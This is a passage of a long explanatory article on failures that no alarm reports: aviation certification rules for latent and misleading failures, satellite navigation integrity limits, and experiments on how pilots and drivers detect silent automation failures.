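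In this model a third sensor barely helps, because the shared term stays the same. The PDS method, a Norwegian alternative, multiplies that term by a factor that depends on how the sensors are arranged. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* reproduces a table in which the factor is 1 for two sensors, 0.5 for three when any one is enough, and 2 for three when two must agree. The two methods can therefore differ by a factor of two on the same equipment. Fitting a second sensor that works on a different principle would probably improve the tank's safety more than settling which method is right.

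### Why a wrong reading counts for more than a blank one

The calculation so far covers devices that fail to act. A display can fail by going blank or by showing something false, and aviation regulators grade the two separately. In the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), guidance for manufacturers of large aeroplanes, the examples include these pairs, graded on the scale that runs up through major and hazardous to catastrophic:

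| Information | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (pitch and roll), on both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Navigation, for both pilots | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Required engine readings, on more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Vertical speed, for both pilots | Major | Major |

A failure's severity grade determines how rare it must be. According to the encyclopaedia entry *AC 25.1309-1*, a major failure may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours on average, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. A false attitude reading on both main displays may therefore have to be up to 10,000 times rarer than a blank one.

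Misleading engine readings can be more dangerous than missing ones. If the thrust display reads too high during take-off, the crew have no reason to stop and may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle beyond it. Blank displays might make them abandon the take-off at high speed, which is dangerous but gives them a chance of stopping safely. The FAA says it has debated the catastrophic grade for misleading engine readings many times and has kept it.

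When the standby compass still works, losing the main heading source is major, while a misleading heading on both main displays is major to hazardous. Heading therefore follows the usual order, in which misleading information is worse than lost information. Losing every heading display is catastrophic, but that case includes the loss of the compass. Losing attitude is also catastrophic once the standby display has gone, so a blank screen is the safer failure only while the pilots have another instrument to use.

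Designers can often turn a misleading reading into a lost one by removing it or putting an X through it. The FAA recommends that one processor compute a value and another flag it when it is wrong, and warns that two identical processors may share a fault. But a monitor that blanks doubtful readings will sometimes blank good ones. Canada's regulator asked the FAA to write into its 2024 rule on system safety the balance between preventing misleading readings and keeping good ones available. The FAA declined, saying in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the published rule with its reasons, that other requirements already covered whether a system is available when needed.

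### The 2024 rule on latent failures

That rule took effect on 26 September 2024 and rewrote section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes. Before then, according to the FAA, its regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane in which a latent failure plus one more failure could cause a catastrophe. The one-in-a-billion limit applied, but it is an average over all flights, so an aeroplane can meet it even if the risk on a minority of flights is higher.

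Suppose a backup valve has a one-in-ten chance of being seized at any moment, and the main valve fails once in 100 million hours. Together, these give one catastrophe in a billion hours, which just meets the limit, but on a tenth of the fleet a main valve failure alone would be catastrophic. Now suppose the backup is seized on only one aeroplane in a million, but the main valve fails every 1,000 hours. The average risk is the same, but the aeroplane with the seized backup is likely to crash within months.

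The new text rules out both designs. For a catastrophe that takes two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once one latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", which by the figures above means below one in 100,000 flight hours;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

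The third condition rules out the first design, and the second condition rules out the other. A design that only just met both numerical limits would still have a risk ten times the overall limit for a catastrophe, because 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 is one in 100 million. The manufacturer therefore has to do better than at least one of those two limits.

The 1-in-1,000 limit also sets a maximum time between inspections. If a valve seizes at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the probability that it has seized reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 hours, so on a cautious reading the airline must inspect it at least every 1,000 hours. The rule makes such inspections, which are aviation's equivalent of the proof test, compulsory where the safety case needs them.

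A broader clause covers any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. The manufacturer must eliminate it as far as practical, or else minimise the time it can stay hidden. The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to these failures as well. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures had to coincide with the hidden one, and the FAA moved the limit into guidance as one way to comply. The clause exempts a system that meets the hazardous and catastrophic limits on the assumption that the latent failure has already happened. That exemption seems sensible, since the safety calculation for such a system doesn't rely on the failure being rare. European rules have had similar criteria for latent failures since 2020, but without the exemption.

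The FAA is stricter about shared causes than the β calculation. Its safety-assessment guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, which it revised alongside the rule, counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If the same sludge could block two sensors, the loss of both would count as a single failure.

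### How late an alarm can be

The 2024 rule also requires aeroplanes to inform the crew of unsafe conditions "in a timely manner", a phrase the FAA added at the request of Boeing and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators. The rule does not set a time limit in seconds, but satellite navigation standards do, because an aeroplane on approach can follow a false position towards the ground.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets these limits in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention. For an approach with vertical guidance of the type called APV-I, the position error must not exceed 40 metres horizontally or 50 metres vertically without an alert. The time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay between the error passing that limit and the warning in the cockpit, is 10 seconds. The integrity risk is the probability that the error passes the limit and no alert comes within that time.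 ICAO allows 2×10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. As a formula,

integrity risk = probability of a dangerous error × probability that no alert comes in time

If dangerous errors occurred on four approaches in a million, the monitor could miss no more than one in 20 of them. An alert that takes longer than the permitted 10 seconds counts as a miss. In 10 seconds, an aeroplane flying at 140 knots on a normal descent path covers about 720 metres and loses 38 metres of height.

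The receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed given the satellites in view. It cannot measure the error directly, since it would need to know the true position. If the protection level is larger than the 40 or 50 metres allowed, the equipment warns the pilots not to use the guidance. The position is usually accurate enough even when this warning appears, so the method inevitably produces some false warnings.

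ICAO allows far more interruptions than undetected errors. Pilots can see when they lose APV-I guidance, and the limit for an unplanned loss is 8×10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. Over a 150-second approach, that comes to about 8×10⁻⁵, or 400 times the allowed integrity risk.

### Where the numbers come from

All these results depend on the failure rates used to calculate them. A constant rate suits electronics in mid-life, but valves corrode and seals harden, so their rates rise with age. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers often assume a constant rate even where it isn't fully true, and that rates in service are often higher than manufacturers suggest. This is partly because manufacturers report mainly random hardware failures during a part's useful life, while users also see failures from wear and mistakes. Because λ_DU × T ÷ 2 is proportional to the rate, a sensor that fails at three times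 the rate on its data sheet is three times as likely as calculated to be dead when needed.

The list of failures may also be incomplete. Diagnostic coverage is calculated only from the dangerous failures that somebody thought of. If the sensor with 90 percent coverage also has one overlooked dangerous failure that occurs at 2×10⁻⁷ per hour and that no self-test catches, its true coverage is only 8 percentage points lower, at 82 percent, but its λ_DU is doubled. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples of non-random failures include a gas detector with its packaging left on, a valve fitted the wrong way round and a detector left in bypass. Databases often exclude installation faults because staff usually find them in the first months.

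The method suits software poorly. Software does not wear out, and a programming error produces the same failure every time the triggering conditions occur. Two computers running the same program will fail together, which makes β close to 100 percent for that error. Lundteigen and Rausand argue that if the triggering conditions arrive at random, so do the failures. This justifies using a failure rate for software, but it doesn't solve the problem with proof tests. A program that passes has only been shown to work under the test conditions, so it can't be treated as good as new for a while, as a valve can.

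The FAA therefore does not rely on failure rates alone for complex systems. It also expects "development assurance", a planned process of checks to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. It defines errors separately from failures, although errors may cause failures, and it describes numerical analysis as a complement to engineering judgement. As a result, a figure of one in a billion for a computerised system covers the hardware better than the software.

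The risk is even harder to calculate for learned components, such as the perception software in automated cars. Nobody can list all the ways a trained network might miss a pedestrian, so there is no agreed total from which to calculate diagnostic coverage. A practical alternative is to measure misses per encounter instead of a failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the software misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, which is feasible. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours the same way would take three billion hours of failure-free driving. Both results hold only for the roads and weather in the test, and an update to the network may invalidate them.

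## How people detect failures that no alarm reports

If no monitor catches a failure, the operator has to notice its effects. Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968), in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance With Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, measured how well airline pilots do this and how much a warning helps. Eighteen pilots, averaging about 16,800 flying hours, each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows. The autopilot was flying, and on most approaches the experimenters made it fail between 450 and 100 feet above the ground.

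The autopilot failed in one of two ways. In a "softover", it slowly moved the controls when it shouldn't have, tilting the aeroplane by about a quarter of a degree per second. In a "passive" failure, it stopped making corrections in either pitch or roll. Pilots failed to notice 5 of 216 softovers within 30 seconds, compared with 39 of 216 passive failures.

The warnings came in three levels. At the lowest, pilots had only the small flags that appear on an instrument when it loses its signal. No flag covered the autopilot, so its failures were unannunciated. The next level added a master caution light, and the highest added a panel that showed which part of the autopilot had failed.

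| Warning | Passive failures missed, out of 72 | Mean response time | Height used before responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument flags only | 21 | 15.7 seconds | 146 feet |
| Flags and caution light | 16 | 14.3 seconds | 144 feet |
| Flags, caution light and panel | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 80 feet |

These times include the five seconds the monitor needed to detect an autopilot failure, so pilots with the panel responded about three and a half seconds after the lights came on. With only the caution light, they took more than nine seconds, because they still had to work out whether the autopilot or an instrument was at fault. The light signalled only that they should "worry", as the researchers put it. Its position may also have slowed them, since it shared a display with lights that came on during every normal approach.

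Without the panel, pilots seem to have detected failures by combining several small signs. When they responded to a pitch failure, the nose had moved by only about 0.6 degrees and the rate of descent had changed by about 60 feet a minute. One pilot wrote that he waited for enough evidence to rule out an ordinary mismatch between two systems. A passive failure is particularly hard to spot because the only sign at first is a missing correction.

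The experimenters also tested a failure whose only cockpit sign was a lamp that did not light. At 50 feet, the autopilot should have begun raising the nose for landing and lit the lamp to show it. The experimenters judged such lamps inadequate as failure warnings below 200 feet, where pilots have little time to notice that one has not lit.

The experiment had weaknesses. The pilots soon knew that something would fail on every approach, so a crew on an ordinary flight would probably miss more failures. Everyone flew the block without a monitor first, so practice could explain part of the later improvement. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the caution light and the panel, because half the pilots used the panel before the light alone. The wind also changed from block to block, and a crosswind could make a dead roll control show up sooner, but a drop from 16 misses to 2 is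 too large to attribute to the wind with much confidence.

### Obvious faults and subtle ones

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, came closer to testing pilots who were not expecting a failure. They told participants that the research was about using autopilots in routine flying, then gave each pilot four malfunctions about 15 minutes apart. The first study had 29 pilots and the second had 24, and both used a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a small single-engine aeroplane.

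The researchers wanted to check an assumption in US certification tests. After a test pilot recognises an autopilot malfunction, he waits three seconds before recovering, and in that time the aeroplane must not bank beyond 60 degrees or overstress its frame. For an obvious fault, testers allow one more second for noticing it. The researchers quoted a 1983 article that found no studies to support the three-second figure.

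The second study produced these times:

| Fault | What the clock measured | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden roll, 12 to 15 degrees a second | First response | 3.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Elevator trim running nose-down | First action | 6.1 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| Slow downward drift in pitch, 0.2 degrees a second | First response | 12.5 seconds | 16.6 seconds |
| Attitude display drifting, with the autopilot following it | First diagnosis | 34.8 seconds | 48.8 seconds |

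The four-second figure was roughly right for the sudden roll. Most pilots turned the control wheel against the roll before or while disconnecting the autopilot, and the average maximum bank was 38 degrees. In the first study, however, even the pilots who disconnected the autopilot straight away took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to a roll of 6 degrees a second.

The assumed three seconds start only when the pilot recognises the problem, so they cover very little of the delay when a fault is subtle. One pilot took 263 seconds to work out that something was wrong with the attitude display. Pilots usually levelled the wings well before they diagnosed the fault, helped by a faint horizon between the simulated cloud layers. In thicker cloud they would have had to compare the display with their other instruments.

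Some of the delay was deliberate, so a late disconnection does not always mean the pilot detected the fault late. In the first study, when the autopilot let the pitch drift, pilots who disconnected it straight away took 17.7 seconds on average, while those who first flew against it took 46.2 seconds. Three never diagnosed the fault and held the aeroplane by hand with the autopilot still engaged. Some employers prefer pilots to "work with" an autopilot that has a mild fault, and an owner may want to gather clues for the repair technician.

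*Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) presents a model that helps explain why slow faults take longer to notice. In the model, a pilot predicts what each instrument should show, compares the prediction with the reading and adds up the differences over time. The pilot decides that something has failed when the total passes a threshold. Paying attention to other instruments makes each comparison less precise.

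The arithmetic is simple if one leaves out the model's filtering. Suppose that the difference grows at a steady rate *r*. After a time *t* it has reached *r* × *t*, and the running total is *r* × *t*² ÷ 2. If the threshold is *A*, then

time to detect = √(2*A* ÷ *r*)

Under the adding-up model, a fault that develops six times more slowly should take √6, or about 2.4, times as long to notice. If pilots reacted once the aeroplane had tilted by some fixed angle, it would take six times as long. In Beringer and Harris's first study, the pilots who disconnected promptly took 5.9 seconds for a roll of 6 degrees a second and 11.7 seconds for one of 1 degree a second, about twice as long. That is much closer to the adding-up model's prediction, although the two groups contained different pilots and the times include reaching for a switch.

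### A warning tone that made no detectable difference

The trim failure was the most dangerous of the eight. Trim is a small adjustable surface that holds the elevator in place so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. In the experiment, the trim motor kept running nose-down. The autopilot held the nose up, much as the autopilot of China Airlines 006 held the wings level, so the aeroplane's attitude hardly changed until the trim became too strong to counter.

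A light marked TRIM came on for all 24 pilots, and half of them also heard a tone. Thirteen pilots, seven with the tone and six without, did not recover before the simulator stopped at excessive speed or in a steep descent near the ground.

This is weak evidence against warning tones. With about 12 pilots in each group, only a very large benefit would have been detectable, and Beringer and Harris ran no statistical test on the recoveries because there were so few. The steady, high-pitched tone (3.1 kilohertz) was also a poor warning. Two pilots in the first study never heard it, possibly because of hearing loss.

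Learning of the failure was only part of the problem. Three-quarters of the pilots responded within ten seconds, but they took an average of 36 seconds to pull the trim motor's circuit breaker, which was the lasting fix. The simulator also presented a worst case, since the real autopilot it imitated disconnects itself when the trim runs away.

### Flying by hand or watching the autopilot

Since the 1970s, experiments have given conflicting results on whether pilots notice a failure sooner when they are flying the aeroplane themselves.

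*Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) separated the effect of workload from that of the pilot's role. According to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, 15 professional pilots landed a simulator with no outside view. They flew some approaches entirely by hand, left others to the autopilot, and shared the rest with it, controlling either the aeroplane's direction or its descent. Pilots took longer to detect failures in whatever they were controlling by hand, and those were the only failures they missed.

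Hand-flying may have kept pilots too busy to look for faults. According to the experiment's abstract, workload was lowest for pilots who only monitored and highest for those actively flying. Gawron reports that workload rose with automation, but this looks like a mistake. Detection times did not simply follow workload, so the pilot's role seems to have mattered too.

Vreuls and colleagues similarly found that pilots who had to fly either pitch or roll by hand for the rest of the approach after an autopilot failure frequently missed a subsequent instrument failure. They did better when they were only watching the autopilot.

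Kessel and Wickens got the opposite result with a simpler task at the University of Illinois. In their experiments, people used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen, or watched an automatic controller do it. Now and then the system began to respond differently to control movements, and participants pressed a trigger when they noticed. Those using the joystick detected the changes faster and more accurately than those watching.

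Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, attributed the advantage to physical feedback. Someone steering can feel their hand adjust to the change, while someone watching has only the screen. Kessel and Wickens tested this a year later by removing the joystick's resistance, and Gawron reports that detection did not get worse. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people can still sense where their arm is without resistance.

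A later experiment supported it. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while they watched, and a second steering task made them worse while they steered. This suggests that watching and steering depend on different mental resources, and that automation therefore changes which distractions make failures harder to detect.

Rouse, an engineer who reviewed the dispute in 1981, proposed that controlling a system helps a person detect failures if it supplies useful clues and leaves enough attention to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work. A joystick task meets both conditions, but landing an airliner without a view of the runway may not, because the pilot has to follow several instruments at once and gusts can disguise a fault.

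The most recent test used one failure of each kind. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aeroplane. In one scenario, an engine lost all its power over a minute. In the other, ice slowly made the elevator less effective and the nose tended to rise. Each pilot faced both problems twice, once flying by hand and once with the autopilot on, with other flights in between to make the repetition less obvious.

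Pilots detected the engine failure in a mean time of just over 20 seconds, whether they were using the autopilot or flying by hand. Thirteen pilots using the autopilot first saw the failing engine's pressure gauge drop, and thirteen flying by hand first felt the aeroplane roll and yaw. Flying by hand gave pilots an extra clue, but the autopilot left them free to look at the engine gauges, and the two advantages seem to have cancelled out.

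No gauge showed the ice. Pilots flying by hand noticed it after 70 seconds on average, compared with 78 for pilots on autopilot, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the very late detections, as eight pilots on autopilot noticed nothing until the aeroplane began to stall, compared with two flying by hand.

Those two pilots had presumably been correcting for the ice all along. The researchers think they pushed forward on the controls or adjusted the trim without being aware of it. Pilots can mask a slow fault from themselves this way, just as the tank's controller masks a leak.

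Pilots also found it easier to notice the ice than to identify it. They often blamed runaway trim, a jammed elevator or shifted cargo, and only six named ice as a plausible cause. The aeroplane was unfamiliar and had no trim indicator, so an airline crew in their usual cockpit might have done better.

Rouse's two conditions fit these results fairly well. They also mean that whether hand-flying or automation is safer depends on the failure. Hand-flying helps most with faults that change how the aeroplane handles, and an autopilot helps most with faults that show up on a gauge the pilot would otherwise be too busy to read.

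### Rare failures and long watches

In most of these experiments, something failed every few minutes, but a real operator may wait months for a failure. People get worse at monitoring within half an hour.

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, so a competing task did not cause it.

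Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop each search sooner.

Pilots may also be worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots each land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon 32 times. A thruster or the radar failed on 24 of the landings for half the pilots and on 8 for the other half. The pilots who saw more failures were better at telling a failure from normal flight, and whether they flew by hand or watched made no significant difference.

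With five pilots in each group, the result only just reached statistical significance. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of failures that the group with fewer failures correctly identified, giving 87.5 percent in the text and about 80 percent in the table. Even that group had a failure on every fourth landing, so the gap between either group and an astronaut who has never seen a failure could be larger than the gap between the two groups.

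Operators can also check automation too little because it is usually right, a problem researchers call complacency. The best-known demonstration is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and balanced the fuel in a set of tanks, while an automatic system dealt with faults on a row of engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch the faults that the system missed.

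For one group of volunteers, the automation always caught the same share of faults, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For another, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the steady automation caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable automation caught about four-fifths. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. Steady automation did not impair fault detection among other volunteers who had only the gauges to watch.

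That last result shows that the volunteers were able to see the faults. With two other tasks to do, they had stopped looking at the gauges often enough. Automation whose reliability varied kept them checking, but designers would not make a system less dependable to get that effect.

In later work that Gawron summarises, people caught 70 percent of engine faults when they monitored the gauges themselves, but less than 40 percent of the faults that the automation missed. Pilots, who had more experience, did better but still caught less than 60 percent when they relied on the automation.

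In the 1993 experiment, even the automation with constant reliability missed a fault every few minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. When people also had to manage the joystick and the fuel, only about half noticed the failure, and fewer noticed it when it came near the end of the session than near the beginning. The experiment combined the three difficulties of a rare failure, a long watch and other work.

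### Moray's objection

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray thought it was unfair to call operators "complacent" for missing a failure. In a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki and another paper in 2003, he pointed out that someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time. A sensible operator looks less often at whatever seldom goes wrong, and so will sometimes miss a failure without being careless. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

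The tank from the first section can illustrate the argument. Suppose that a camera shows the real water level, and that glancing at it takes the operator *k* seconds away from other work. The level sensor jams λ times a second on average (a very small number), and each second that a jam goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing *c* seconds of work. If the operator looks every T seconds, a jam lasts T ÷ 2 on average before the next look, just as a hidden failure lasts half the interval between proof tests. The total cost per second is

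*k* ÷ T + λ × *c* × T ÷ 2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2*k* ÷ (λ × *c*))

If a glance takes five seconds, the sensor jams once in 1,000 hours and *c* is 1,000, the best interval between glances is about three minutes. If a better sensor jams only once in 100,000 hours, the best interval is 32 minutes. But the tank overflows 21 minutes after the sensor jams, so an operator who checks every 32 minutes would discover about one in three jams too late.

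Moray was right about that operator, who followed the calculation exactly. The calculation was at fault because it treated every minute that the failure went unnoticed as equally harmful, when nearly all the harm comes when the tank overflows. To prevent an overflow, the operator would have to check at least every 20 minutes or so, however rarely the sensor jams. If other work makes that impossible, the plant needs a second sensor with its own alarm, and telling the operator to be more vigilant will not help.

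Other researchers answered Moray by working out what people ought to check. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed its faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers knew which readings a careful person would check before accepting it. The students skipped some of them, although they knew that the software could be wrong. Comparing what people check with what they should check meets Moray's condition, at least for checking a diagnosis. It is harder to judge how well people watch for a failure that may never come, because how often they should look depends on how one values the harm it could cause.

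An older study also casts doubt on the idea that people miss failures only because they are sensibly looking elsewhere. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing them, and people still missed failures. Evidently, people can look at a gauge without thinking about what it shows. The dispute has since narrowed. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency mainly as a matter of how people divide their attention between tasks, which is close to Moray's position.

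### Controls that move with the autopilot

On many aircraft, the control column and wheel move as the autopilot steers, so pilots can see and feel what it is doing. Engineers call these back-driven controls. Many newer aircraft send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically, and in some of these the controls stay still while the autopilot flies.

In the icing scenario, van den Eijkel and colleagues found that the moving column was the main clue for pilots using the autopilot. Twelve of the 20 noticed the ice because the column was creeping forward, and the other eight noticed it only at the stall. Those eight included two of the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column and six of the seven who did not. Pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average.

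The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Even so, the difference is large, and resting a hand on the controls takes almost no effort. Some of the pilots said their airlines already recommend keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet.

A moving column does not help with every failure. Thirteen pilots were also holding it during the engine failure on autopilot, but none of them named its movement as the first clue. At 20 seconds, when the average pilot noticed the problem, the wheel had probably turned only about 10 degrees. A moving column also would not reveal the passive failures in the 1968 experiment, because the autopilot had stopped moving the controls. It is most useful when the autopilot is making large corrections that mask a problem and no gauge shows the cause.

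### Practice failures

If people miss failures because they rarely see any, one remedy is to show them more. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested inserting artificial failures at unpredictable moments during quiet periods. Airport security already does something similar. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was a test.

The evidence from pilots is mixed. In the first study by Beringer and Harris, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently responded faster to three of the four malfunctions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. But several of the same pilots took part in the second study nine months later, and they did no better than newcomers. The effect of one session may have worn off by then, or the earlier correlations may have had another cause, such as recent flying in general.

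People seem to check automation more thoroughly if they have experienced its errors in training than if they have only been warned about them. Bahner and colleagues let some of their students experience wrong diagnoses during training and only told the others that these could occur. The first group later checked more of the readings they needed.

Operators who are given practice failures during real operation may mistake the next real failure for another exercise. Someone also has to make sure that the exercise ends when a real problem starts. Simulators avoid both problems, but pilots go into a simulator expecting failures, unlike on an ordinary flight. Practice failures are better suited to baggage screening, because the computer can remove the false weapon from the image at once and the bag can wait.

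### Periodic manual control

Another remedy is to give the task back to the operator occasionally. In a 1996 experiment with the same gauges, joystick and fuel tanks, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people take over the automated gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session. These people caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. Marquez and Ramirez note a related, earlier finding by Kessel and Wickens that people who first practised steering were later better at detecting failures when they only watched. Both results suggest that operators learn how a system normally behaves by handling it.

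Many airline pilots seem to have reached the same conclusion without the experiments. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots who flew highly automated aircraft at a major US airline. About 85 percent said they flew by hand as much as weather and tiredness allowed, and only 6 percent switched the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off. One pilot treated the automation like "a student pilot", and others described habits that keep them checking, such as reading each autopilot mode change aloud or comparing the computer's fuel and arrival-time estimates with their own.

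The pilots were describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are. One experienced check pilot in the same survey complained that most of his colleagues did not back up the automation with basic instrument readings. Bhana also did not measure whether pilots who fly by hand more often are better at catching failures. The timing of manual practice probably matters too. Flying by hand during a quiet stretch in good weather lets pilots learn how the aeroplane normally handles. Doing so on a busy approach in cloud could recreate the conditions in which Ephrath and Curry's pilots missed failures that they caught when the autopilot was flying.

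## Silent failures of driving automation

The pilots in the icing experiment had more than a minute to notice that something was wrong. A driver usually has a few seconds, because the car is about a metre from the edge of its lane and may soon reach an obstacle. Most drivers also have no training in supervising automation.

When a car detects that its camera is blocked, or that it is about to leave the roads it can handle, it can issue a takeover request, an alert for the driver to resume control. If the software follows the wrong line or fails to detect a pedestrian, it detects no fault and so gives no alert. In March 2018, a Tesla near Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier at about 70 miles per hour. The NTSB found that worn lane markings had probably misled the system, which gave the driver no alert before the crash.

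SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time and catch any failure the software misses. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request, so the car has to detect nearly all of its own failures. Most driving automation on sale today is Level 2.

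### With a takeover request

Most experiments have tested takeover requests. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, and when the request was audible or vibrating rather than purely visual or absent. TRL (2021), a British transport research company, cites strong evidence from a meta-analysis that using a handheld device slows takeover. Drivers tend to use whatever time they have, sometimes to finish what they were doing, and may drift out of their lane in the first few seconds after taking over.

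Automated cars typically ask the driver to take over five to seven seconds before a hazard, because sensors can't detect most hazards much earlier, according to *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022). In research the paper cites, drivers given an extra second of notice respond only about 0.27 seconds later, which leaves them most of that second for steering and braking. Other work it cites suggests that drivers need 20 to 40 seconds to fully stabilize the car.

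Pakdamanian and colleagues gave drivers a mild warning about 40 seconds before the request to take over, in a form that suited what each driver was doing. Someone playing a game on a phone got a text message, and someone watching a film felt the seat vibrate. The 19 drivers whose results they analysed took over more safely with these warnings than when every warning was spoken. But the experimenters knew when each hazard would appear. A car that detects a fallen tree five seconds ahead can't give 40 seconds' warning of it, although it could for a motorway exit on its map.

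If the driver ignores a request to take over, a highly automated car can keep to its lane and then stop at the side of the road (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025, *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*). In a silent failure, the car does not detect the problem, so it neither issues the request nor starts this manoeuvre.

### Drifting out of the lane

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested what drivers do when automated steering fails without a request to take over. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty drivers travelled at 70 miles per hour on a motorway in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. In each of two 12-minute drives, the automation switched off six times. Each time, the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, the car began to drift, and a dashboard symbol changed silently.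 There was no obstacle, so drivers had until the car left its lane to respond.

On one drive the participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On the other they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen. Every driver eventually responded to every failure, but they took longer and left the lane more often on the drive with the arrow search.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because drivers had been told in the instructions that the automation would fail "with no other warning", and it failed every one to three minutes. The failures were also not completely unannounced, since a symbol appeared on the dashboard, although, like the unwatched lamp behind the tank operator, it was useful only to someone who happened to look.

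Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied how quickly the car went wrong. Their drivers supervised a simulated car on a tight bend in trials of 15 seconds. At some point the steering developed a constant error, from barely noticeable to severe, and drivers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The researchers defined the time available as how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. On average, in seconds,

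time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

When a silent failure left drivers four seconds to respond, they took about 2.2 seconds and had 1.8 left. When it left them eight, they took 4.8 and had 3.2 left. Each extra second available therefore delayed the response by 0.64 seconds, more than twice the 0.27-second delay for takeover requests. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different driving tasks. A plausible explanation is that a takeover request is equally loud whether the hazard is near or far, while a gentle drift is harder to notice than a sharp one, as slow autopilot faults were in the cockpit experiments. A silent failure that develops slowly is safer than a fast one, but by less than the extra time suggests.

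In some trials, drivers also counted target letters they heard, a task that left their eyes free. In these trials they took over with about 0.1 seconds less time remaining, and their steering corrections were about 12 percent smaller for the same degree of urgency. The effect was small compared with the ordinary variation in response times. Of that variation, 61 percent came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next and 35 percent came from differences between drivers, so choosing only quick drivers would leave most of it.

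Drivers left the road in only nine trials (0.25 percent), but the simulation treated the car as a single point, so a real car would have been halfway over the edge before it was recorded as leaving the road. When Mole and colleagues used their model to simulate plausible failures on the road, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

### Watching the hazard and not acting

When the car drifts, its movement gives the driver a clue, but when the software misses an obstacle, the car continues smoothly towards it. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and Forcolin, 2019) examines braking when adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep its distance from the one in front, silently stops doing so. According to Mole and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers took longer to brake than when they were driving manually.

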